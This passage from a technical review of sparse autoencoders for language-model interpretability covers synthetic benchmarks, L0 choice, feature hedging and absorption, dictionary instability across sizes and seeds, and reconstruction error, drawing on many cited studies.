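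| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The matching pursuit SAE reconstructs activations best but has the worst detection score. It chooses latents one at a time, each time subtracting what the latest latent explains and then finding the best match to the remainder. This encoder is more powerful than the usual single-step one, and the previous section gave reasons to want a more powerful encoder. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, the SAE's explained variance rose while both recovery scores fell. It was using chance overlaps between directions to rebuild activations from the wrong latents.

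Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used the true labels to train a probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes averaged an F1 of 0.97, so a simple linear classifier can detect these features almost perfectly. The SAEs do worse because they have to find the features without labels.

A later post, *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, reports that Anthropic's Claude closed most of this gap. Claude ran experiments on the benchmark, with occasional suggestions from a person, and raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and the direction match from 0.78 to 0.84. Among other changes, it introduced an encoder, based on a 2010 paper, that refines its output over a few rounds. Using more than three rounds improved reconstruction but worsened recovery, as with matching pursuit. Early trials on language models gave mixed results, and the new encoder failed there at the setting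 that had worked on the benchmark.

High detection scores don't guarantee correct directions. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that small probes on SAE latents detected single features in this benchmark with over 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, while the direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The ranking in the table is also disputed. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last. At 20 active latents, its average best cosine was 0.31, compared with 0.64 for TopK, a design that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include. The two groups score directions differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also adjusted some of their training methods to suit the benchmark, while Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their earlier test. Nobody has shown which difference reverses the order, so neither ranking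 is yet a safe guide to which design recovers features best.

### How the wrong L0 mixes features

Training an SAE requires choosing its L0, either directly or through the sparsity penalty. Researchers often treat this choice as a matter of taste, a tradeoff between a simpler description and a more accurate one. In an earlier paper, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued that there is a correct L0, and that setting it too high or too low produces latents that mix several features.

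A two-feature example shows why. Suppose "tree" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and "sidewalk" has the direction $(0, 1)$, each with strength 1 whenever it is present. Of 30 inputs, 10 contain only a tree, 10 only a sidewalk, and 10 both. The SAE has two latents, matching the number of features.

Suppose first that L0 is too low, with only one latent allowed per input. If the latents have the correct directions, the 20 inputs with a single feature come out perfectly. On each of the other 10, the SAE has to leave out one feature, which costs a squared error of 1, so the total error is 10. Now turn the tree latent towards "sidewalk", to the direction $(0.85, 0.53)$:

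- Each input with only a tree now has an error of 0.28.
- Each input with both has an error of 0.11 instead of 1.
- The sidewalk latent has not moved, so inputs with only a sidewalk still have no error.

The total is now 3.8, the lowest any two directions can achieve with one active latent, so training pushes the tree latent away from the true direction. Researchers usually compare SAEs by reconstruction at a given L0, and by that measure the mixed dictionary easily beats the correct one.

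If L0 is too high, the problem is different. Allow two latents on every input, and the correct directions give no error at all. But so do the false directions $(1, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$ from the previous section. They rebuild an input with only a tree as

$$1.33 \times (1, -0.5) + 0.67 \times (-0.5, 1) = (1, 0).$$

Using the extra latent doesn't increase a TopK SAE's loss, so training doesn't favor the true pair. Training does favor it in a BatchTopK SAE with exactly the right budget, 40 active latents across the 30 inputs. The true pair can reconstruct the inputs without error within this budget, while the false pair would need 60 active latents.

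An experiment by Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, shows how large the effect of a high L0 can be. They developed a training method called group bias adaptation, which adjusts each latent's bias so that the latent becomes active at a chosen frequency. The bias is a constant that the encoder adds to the latent's score, and lowering it makes the latent active less often. They based the method on their observation that a latent reliably learns a feature when the two are active equally often, which they call neuron resonance.

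Lamsiyah and colleagues report a comparison of group bias adaptation with TopK on artificial data with 128 features. A feature counted as recovered if a latent matched its direction with a cosine of at least 0.9. TopK recovered 126 features (98.4%) with 20 active latents but only 30 (23.4%) with 50. Group bias adaptation recovered all 128 when its target frequencies covered those of the features, but only five (3.9%) when they did not. Chen and colleagues proved that a simplified version of the method recovers every feature under certain conditions on the data. Users of group bias adaptation therefore don't need to know the right number of active latents (L0), but they do need to choose target frequencies that cover the right range. This is easier because they can include many frequencies at once.

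*Sparse but Wrong* proposes a way to estimate the right L0 for a language model from the trained SAE, and concludes that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. Even when the true L0 is known, matching it may not give the best results. On SynthSAEBench, lowering L0 from 25 to 20 raised BatchTopK's F1 from 0.73 to 0.82, although the true L0 for the most common features is about 25. Decode Research attributes this to absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs.

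### How a narrow dictionary merges features

A sparse autoencoder can also mix features when L0 is right, if it has fewer latents than there are features and the features are somewhat correlated. Both conditions almost certainly hold for language models. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this problem feature hedging.

Take "tree" and "sidewalk" again, but now with a single latent, which is active with strength 1 whenever there is a tree. The SAE can also add a constant to every reconstruction, the decoder bias $b_d$. It therefore outputs $b_d$ when there is no tree and $b_d + d$ when there is one, where $d$ is the latent's direction. Squared error is lowest when each output equals the average of the activations it stands for. The best direction is therefore the difference between the two averages:

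$$d = \text{tree} + \big[P(\text{sidewalk} \mid \text{tree}) - P(\text{sidewalk} \mid \text{no tree})\big] \times \text{sidewalk}.$$

If sidewalks appear in 60% of inputs with a tree and 10% of inputs without one, the best direction is $(1, 0.5)$. The latent detects trees perfectly, but whenever it fires, it also adds 0.5 times the sidewalk feature. If trees appear in 20% of inputs, adding this sidewalk component lowers the average squared error from 0.16 to 0.12. A researcher who used the latent to make a model write about trees would also push it towards sidewalks.

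The size of the added part depends only on the correlation. If sidewalks were equally common with and without trees, the bracket would be zero and the latent would have the true direction. If sidewalks were rarer near trees, the latent's direction would be the tree direction minus some of the sidewalk direction. Adding a second latent, for "sidewalk", would remove the problem, because the SAE could then represent each feature separately with no error.

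On SynthSAEBench, a decoder with 4,096 latents reached a direction match of only about 0.87 even when its latents had exactly the right activity, according to the post on Claude's experiments. This is the situation in the formula, repeated thousands of times. Better encoders can't get past that limit, so the post suggests that any further progress would need a different reconstruction loss.

### What artificial data can and cannot show

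All these tests assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, which is what we want to find out about language models. Good results therefore show that an SAE can find this structure where it exists, but not that language models have it. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that every SAE design has its own built-in assumption about the geometry of the data, which affects the concepts it can extract. A design can therefore do best on artificial data because its assumption happens to match how the data was made.

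Failures seem more informative than successes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test, because they think an SAE that fails when the assumption holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is good if the artificial data are easier than a language model in every respect, but they may be harder in some. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension, with an average of 20 active at once in a space of only 100 dimensions. An SAE design that fails there might do better in a model with thousands of dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to choose a realistic amount of overlap between feature directions, about what they would expect from a billion features in a model the size of the smallest Gemma 2. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchy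 goes.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have some evidence that their data resemble a real language model's. SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns that researchers had already seen in language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs find good features despite reconstructing poorly, and supervised probes outperform SAEs. Different kinds of data could produce the same patterns, though. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAEs are held back by their design and training rather than by a flaw in the linear representation hypothesis. Their results show that poor training is enough to cause such failures, but a language model could also have features that are not single directions, in which case both problems would occur together.

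### Trained networks with partly known answers

Another approach is to study a network that learned its own representations on a task where researchers know some of what it must represent, such as a board game. A network that has learned to predict legal moves in chess or Othello from lists of earlier moves is never shown the board, but linear probes can read the positions of the pieces from its activations.

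Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs on models trained on board games in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*. They listed properties of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and looked for the latent that best detected each one. They also reconstructed the whole board using latents that, when active, nearly always indicated some property correctly. The SAEs recovered much of the board. They recovered far more than SAEs trained on a network with random weights, but less than linear probes.

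The network learned its own representation, so when an SAE misses a property on the researchers' list, the fault may lie in the list. In a network trained on Othello, early linear probes for the colour of each disc did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes for that distinction worked very well. An SAE that found the network's real features would have scored badly against a list of black and white discs.

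Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) addressed this problem in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* by testing their list of features before using it to judge SAEs. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To answer correctly with "Mary", the indirect object, the model needs to track the two names and their order. The researchers used labelled examples to compute a direction for each possible value of these attributes, such as "the indirect object is Mary". This supervised dictionary approximated the activations well, and swapping its directions changed the model's answers as intended, so it is a good description of what the model uses on this task. Other good descriptions may exist.

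They then trained SAEs on sentences of this type and on ordinary web text. The SAEs had interpretable latents for the task, but editing these latents controlled the model less well than editing the supervised directions. Sometimes the dictionary lacked a concept that mattered to the answer because another concept had a slightly larger effect on the activations. The researchers call this occlusion, and it is a natural result of a training loss that rewards an SAE only for the size of what it reconstructs. Some features with only two values, such as which name came first, also split into many latents that were harder to interpret.

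The most recent test of this kind uses much larger models. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The 159 known concepts are combinations of a word and its role, such as "actor as subject". For three language models and three embedding models, they trained standard TopK SAEs and other SAEs with an additional loss that ties latents to the known concepts. They measured quality as the probability that a concept's latent is more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it, so guessing would score 50%.

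The ordinary SAEs scored between 94.0% and 97.9% on the language models, but between 72.5% and 92.6% on the embedding models. The supervised SAEs scored at least 97.3% on every model. Better reconstruction again did not mean higher quality. On ModernBERT, an embedding model, the ordinary SAE had a higher explained variance than the supervised one (0.98 compared with 0.97) but a much lower quality score (72.5% compared with 99.99%). The better results on language models are encouraging, but the test used short sentences with one fixed pattern, which are much simpler than ordinary text.

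Zhang and McCoy also computed SAEs from a fitted formula instead of training them directly on the activations. The formula has one vector for each word and one for each role, multiplies the two to represent a combination such as "actor as subject", and adds up the results for the whole sentence. These SAEs scored between 94.9% and 99.98%. If the formula describes the models correctly, "actor as subject" and "actor as object" share a component for the word, and all the subjects share one for the role. A standard dictionary lists the 159 combinations as separate directions, so even if it recovered every direction perfectly, it would not show how the model builds them from words and roles.

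## Why does the learned dictionary change with its size, the random seed and the data?

Researchers can check a dictionary without knowing the model's true features by training another one and comparing the two. If SAEs find the features that are in the model, SAEs with different sizes, starting weights or training text should find many of the same ones, but often they do not. Some of the differences have known causes, and common latents are much more consistent than rare ones.

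### General latents split as the dictionary grows

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues noticed that one latent in a small dictionary is often replaced by several more specific ones in a larger dictionary, which they called feature splitting. One of their latents was active on base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary instead had one latent for the letters in base64 text, one for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes readable text.

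Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with an uppercase "L" and another for tokens that start with a lowercase "l". A researcher can easily find both and use them together. But when a punctuation latent splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, the dictionary no longer has a latent for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that concept.

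### How absorption lowers the loss

Sometimes the general latent survives but develops exceptions, which are harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues named this absorption. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as the direction $(1, 0)$ and "snake" as $(0, 1)$, each with strength 1 when present. The word "sun" then has the activation $(1, 0)$, and "snake", which has both features, has $(1, 1)$. Two different dictionaries rebuild both words perfectly:

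| | General latent's direction | Specific latent's direction | Code for "sun" | Code for "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| Absorption | $(1, 0)$ | $(0.71,\,0.71)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(0,\,1.41)$ |

In the second dictionary, the "snake" latent also includes the "starts with S" direction, so "snake" activates one latent instead of two, with no loss of accuracy. Total activity also falls, as it did for "dog" and "labrador". Training for sparsity therefore favours absorption. An ordinary encoder can produce these codes. If it scores the general "starts with S" latent by subtracting the activation's second entry from its first, the score is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "snake", so the latent detects words that start with S, except "snake".

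Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that the second feature occurred only together with the first. The first latent stopped activating on inputs that contained both features, and the second latent's direction became a mixture of the two features' directions. The other two latents stayed correct.

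### Absorption in real models

Looking for absorption in a language model requires a concept with a known answer for every token. Chanin and colleagues used first letters, mainly in Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. One of these SAEs has a latent that looks like a good detector of tokens starting with "S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short", where a separate latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction a linear probe finds for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of that direction.

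Ablating the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent did. Removing the "starts with S" component from the latent before ablating it nearly eliminated the effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a latent that seemed to be about something else.

Their absorption rate extends this test to many tokens. For each letter, they find the latent or group of split latents that detects it. They then collect the tokens where the probe identifies the letter but none of these latents is active. A token counts as absorbed if one other latent has a much larger ablation effect than the rest and a direction that overlaps with the probe's. The rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe gets right.

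Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because the test misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the general latent is only weakened. An inactive latent therefore doesn't show that the information is absent, as Lamsiyah and colleagues also conclude. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector.

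Matryoshka SAEs penalize absorption because their training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the nested dictionaries. Suppose the inner dictionary has a latent for "starts with S", and only the outer one has a latent for "snake". If the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "snake", the inner dictionary outputs $(0, 0)$ where the activation is $(1, 1)$, a squared error of 2. If that latent is active with strength 1, the squared error is 1.

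This works in practice, according to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". At 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and the general latent no longer activated on it. On Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had much lower absorption rates than the alternatives and slightly worse reconstruction. Some loss in reconstruction is expected, because "snake" again takes two active latents, which leaves one fewer for everything else.

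The inner dictionary is also narrow, so it is prone to the hedging described in the previous section. If one S-word in ten is "snake", the best direction for a lone "starts with S" latent is $(1, 0.1)$. Nesting also does not guarantee the same latents in another training run or at another L0, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

### Is there a correct size?

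Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that enlarging a dictionary is not enough to make it the right one. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

To test completeness, researchers moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Adding a latent tended to reduce the error unless the smaller SAE already had a close counterpart, in which case the error tended to rise because the combined SAE represented the same thing twice. In GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information as well as being coarser.

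To test whether SAE latents are atomic, researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of its own 2,304 latents. It split an "Einstein" latent into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The capital-E component is what we would expect if the "Einstein" latent had absorbed a more general feature for words starting with that letter.

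Larger dictionaries can also gain sparsity by combining independent features. If three colours and three shapes each have their own latent, the dictionary has six latents, and two are active for each object. A dictionary with nine latents can instead use one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active per object.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave much of the latents unexplained. But the result still casts doubt on whether latents in a large dictionary are atomic. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

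### The same data with a different seed

Dictionaries of different sizes have to differ, but the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights, should not matter if the data determine the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order, and changed only the seed. They then paired latents across the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

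The SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, shared 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

Dictionaries trained with different seeds overlapped less when they had more latents or more latents active per token. They overlapped more after longer training, and more with the original L1 design than with TopK. Absorption is probably not the main cause of the differences between seeds, since allowing more active latents should reduce absorption, yet it lowered the overlap.

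In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token, to see which latents change between runs. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a match, meaning a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were near that average. About 52% had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%.

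The stable latents matter more for reconstruction. They are active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for the unstable ones. Of the 64 latents active on a typical token, about 38 are stable and 3 are unstable. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency. The unstable latents were more often about spelling fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Longer training reduced their number at first, but their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

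The unstable latents differ from run to run, but as a group they occupy much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them crowded into a single plane. Latents for the other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the crowded plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can rebuild the same points in a plane, so each run can learn a different set.

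This may be only part of the explanation for GPT-2, where the unstable latents have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The unstable latents are therefore spread over far more than a single plane. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

### More data, and different data

Too little training data could also explain some of the disagreement. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations. They used Paulo and Belrose's criterion to compare each one with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the proportion of shared latents rose from 2.2% to 16.9% to 28.9%. For the L1 design, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%.

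Reconstruction was close to the reference with far less data than this, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the individual latents have settled. More data did not systematically reduce absorption, which makes sense if the loss causes absorption.

These percentages may be too high. Ghosh and colleagues give three matched pairs of latents as examples, and two of those pairs have the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, that would be unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. If they did, runs with different seeds would probably share fewer latents.

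Peng and colleagues are much more optimistic. Their theorems, covered earlier, imply that larger dictionaries should keep the most common features and add rarer ones. They tested this on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using SAEs of nine sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents. They did not test the activations of a model that predicts the next token, but they say that testing residual streams is a natural next step.

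Of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% (Gemini) and 69.4% (Nemotron) had a match in all five larger SAEs.

They then compared SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text, such as one built from Wikipedia data and one with no Wikipedia data. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match. Their baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the directions in which the data vary most. Most pairs of PCA dictionaries shared almost no directions, and none shared more than 15%.

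Finally, they tested hierarchies with known answers: the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. Average detection was best in the two largest dictionaries at every level of all three hierarchies. Some general latents disappeared as the dictionary grew and then came back. The figures below show how often the Gemini latent for words starting with "a" was active on words with three particular beginnings:

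| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this with latents that mix several true features, which they call molecules. For example, if the true features are "pet", "dog" and "cat", the best dictionary with one latent uses a mixture that is active on all pets. The best dictionary with two latents uses "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent covers pets in general. A dictionary with three latents can represent each feature separately.

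The third step needs more than room. In the "snake" example, absorption gave a perfect reconstruction because the two strengths were always equal. If the strengths of "pet" and "dog" vary separately, one mixed latent can't reconstruct every dog exactly, and a separate "pet" latent reduces the error. But the SAE can use the separate latent only if the limit on active latents allows it.

In the main experiment, the limit on active latents rose with dictionary size, from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the two largest. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every size, the "a" latent no longer disappeared temporarily. So the looser limit probably contributed at least as much as the extra width to the general latent's return. This fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption is worse at low L0.

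### Do the results conflict?

The studies use the same cosine threshold of 0.7, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Study | Model | Latents | What changed | Latents matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Seed | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Seed | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Seed | 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 50 or 500 million activations | 29% |
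| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | Seed | 87% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | Seed | 55% |
| Peng and colleagues | Both embedding models | 4,096 | Size (match in all five larger SAEs) | 69–73% |
| Peng and colleagues | Both embedding models | 16,384 | Text collection | 26–59% |

Much of the apparent conflict between the reported figures comes from dictionary size. With 32,768 latents and only the seed changed, Peng and colleagues found that 55% of latents matched. Paulo and Belrose found 42% at the same size, but under a stricter rule that also required the encoder directions to match. The headline figure of 70% comes from dictionaries with 4,096 latents.

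The two groups also emphasise different sides of the same trend. Paulo and Belrose stress that the shared proportion falls as dictionaries grow, and conclude that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. In the Gemini dictionaries, the proportion of latents with a match in every larger SAE also fell, from 73% at 4,096 latents to 48% at 32,768. But the number of such latents rose from about 3,000 to about 16,000. (The second test was easier, since it involved two larger dictionaries instead of five.)

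Like Gerasimov and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active latents tended to be shared and the rarest tended not to be, though with many exceptions. Peng and colleagues found, as their theory predicts, that persistent latents tend to be active more often than non-persistent ones. In their dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, when one latent of each kind is picked at random, the persistent one is more frequently active in 80 to 92% of cases.

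Allowing more latents to be active on each input (a higher L0) reduces absorption but tends to make dictionaries less reproducible. In the GPT-2 experiments, raising L0 from 32 to 80 increased the proportion of unstable latents from 5% to 12%. In the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE, raising it from 32 to 128 reduced the proportion of latents that persisted in larger dictionaries from 73% to 59%. This is probably because a small dictionary covers only some of the features active on each input, so it needs a lower L0. If L0 is set too high, the spare latents allow several equally good solutions, as in the "tree" and "sidewalk" example. If so, L0 should increase with the size of the dictionary, but nobody knows how quickly.

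The results are therefore compatible with a fixed set of common features that most dictionaries recover, but they do not settle whether the rare, unstable latents are poor approximations to further fixed features or arbitrary divisions of what the common features leave unexplained. Peng and colleagues expect mixed latents to separate in larger dictionaries with the right sparsity, while Leask and colleagues doubt that any size will be enough. Repeating the tests of persistence on a language model's residual stream would help decide between these views.

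### Training for consistency

Some researchers try to make dictionaries more consistent by changing how they are trained. Wang and colleagues extended the Matryoshka idea from a few nested dictionaries to one for every latent. In their Ordered SAEs, the first latent is trained to reconstruct the activation as well as it can alone, as are the first two together, the first three, and so on. This training also fixes the order of the latents, which can differ between two ordinary SAEs that contain the same ones.

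On artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, Ordered SAEs matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for ordinary SAEs and about 0.50 for Matryoshka SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, the order of the latents was more consistent and roughly the first thousand latents were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the Ordered SAEs were less stable over the whole dictionary of 4,096.

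Gerasimov and colleagues combined the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the combined dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. During that training, some latents moved towards less reproducible directions, so these directions apparently help with reconstruction.

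### Why a stable latent may still be wrong

Different runs on the same data with the same loss can all produce the same error. For example, a latent for "starts with S, except snake" lowers the loss whatever the seed, so it may well appear in every run. In the artificial data used by Wang and colleagues, matched latents from two ordinary SAEs were closer to each other (average cosine 0.57) than to the true features (0.48).

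The most reproducible design is not necessarily the most accurate. In the GPT-2 experiments, about 81% of latents in an L1 SAE were stable, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE at a similar L0. Yet the L1 design had the worst direction match of the five designs in the SynthSAEBench table. PCA is an even clearer example, because it gives the same directions on every run over the same data, yet few researchers would take those directions for a model's features. The comparison across text collections is a harder test because PCA fails it.

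SAEs can also learn similar latents because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's researchers that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed, and they suspect this is why another group had found closely matching latents in SAEs for neighbouring layers.

Stability across runs is still informative. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, so stability in the trained model must partly reflect something the model learned. But a stable latent could represent a mixture of features or a general feature with exceptions, and Lamsiyah and colleagues note that recurrence does not validate a latent's meaning.

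A latent that appears in one training run but not in another may still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose found one such latent that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The other run may have missed a real feature or divided the same information among other latents.

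## What parts of the model's activity do the learned features leave out?

Even a dictionary that came out the same in every training run would not reproduce activations exactly. What it misses on a given token is the reconstruction error,

$$e = h - \hat h,$$

the activation minus its sparse reconstruction. Researchers also call it the SAE's dark matter. It can be large. According to Shi and colleagues, the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% in the error. A dictionary can also lose something without making any error, because its latents can add up to the right activation and still hide a pattern that runs across many of them.

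### How much does the error matter?

To find out, researchers run the model with $\hat h$ in place of $h$ and measure the rise in its prediction loss. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They often convert the result into a score,

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L},$$

where $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. A harmless reconstruction scores 100%.

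*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports scores of 99.6 to 99.7% for ordinary SAEs on GPT-2. Such scores can make a reconstruction seem better than it is, because replacing an activation with zeros does so much damage. If the normal loss is 3.0, zeros raise it to 10.0, and the reconstruction raises it to 3.1, the score is 98.6%, yet the model typically gives the right token a probability about 10% lower than before. Some researchers use the average activation instead of zeros, so their scores are not comparable with these.

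The size of an error doesn't reliably indicate how much it matters. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 latents for the direction with the most variance at one site, although changing that direction had no effect on the model after the first token. Another SAE, trained to preserve the model's output, used two latents for it. Conversely, in one experiment on concepts in a language model, a component with only 6 to 7% of the variance accounted for most of the effect. Swapping in another concept's component put that concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping everything else did so in 5%.

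### What does the error contain?

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of an SAE's error a single matrix can predict from the activation. If an SAE had no latents for some direction, the error would contain the activation's whole component along that direction, and a matrix could compute that component exactly. On SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the best matrix explained between 15 and 72% of the variance in the error, averaged over the error's entries. A linear function of the activation explained more of the variance in the error's squared length, between 70 and 95%. The activation can therefore be used to predict fairly well which tokens an SAE will reconstruct badly, and these were mostly the same tokens for larger and smaller SAEs.

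The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, with L0 fixed, the rest stayed at about the same share of the activation's variance at every dictionary size, though it fell when more latents could be active. Replacing the usual encoder with a slower search for the best code reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed this remainder, so the encoder's weakness is probably not the main cause. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the remainder also affects the model's predictions.

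For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the unexplained share of variance for a dictionary of $n$ latents as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million, and never falls below 18.6%. That minimum is an extrapolation beyond the measured sizes, and Shi and colleagues point out that it doesn't establish a limit for every recovery method.

Tests with known answers suggest that part of the error comes from features too rare for the dictionary to include. Another part may be dense activity, which is present to some degree on most inputs, so a sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from representing it. The OpenAI team behind TopK SAEs proposed something similar and trained SAEs on random noise for comparison. Their fits imply that doubling the dictionary size reduces the error by about 3% on noise and 16% on GPT-2 activations, so unstructured activity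 would be very hard for an SAE to learn. The SAE may also add errors that correspond to nothing in the model. Researchers have not established how much each source contributes.

The error also matters for circuits, which researchers build from sparse latents to explain how a model reaches an answer. They usually keep the errors as extra, unexplained terms. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Marks and colleagues in which removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the circuit's performance, while removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm. For the same reason, an edit to a latent should leave the error in place. To change the code from $z$ to $z'$, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using $h + D(z' - z)$ as the new activation. Inserting the edited reconstruction alone would mix the effect of the edit with that of deleting the error.

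### Features that are not single directions

An SAE gives each latent one direction, but some concepts need more than one dimension. The days of the week repeat, so a natural way to represent them is as seven points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports such circles for days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only a layer's activity in the circle's plane from one prompt to another had most of the effect of copying all of the layer's activity.

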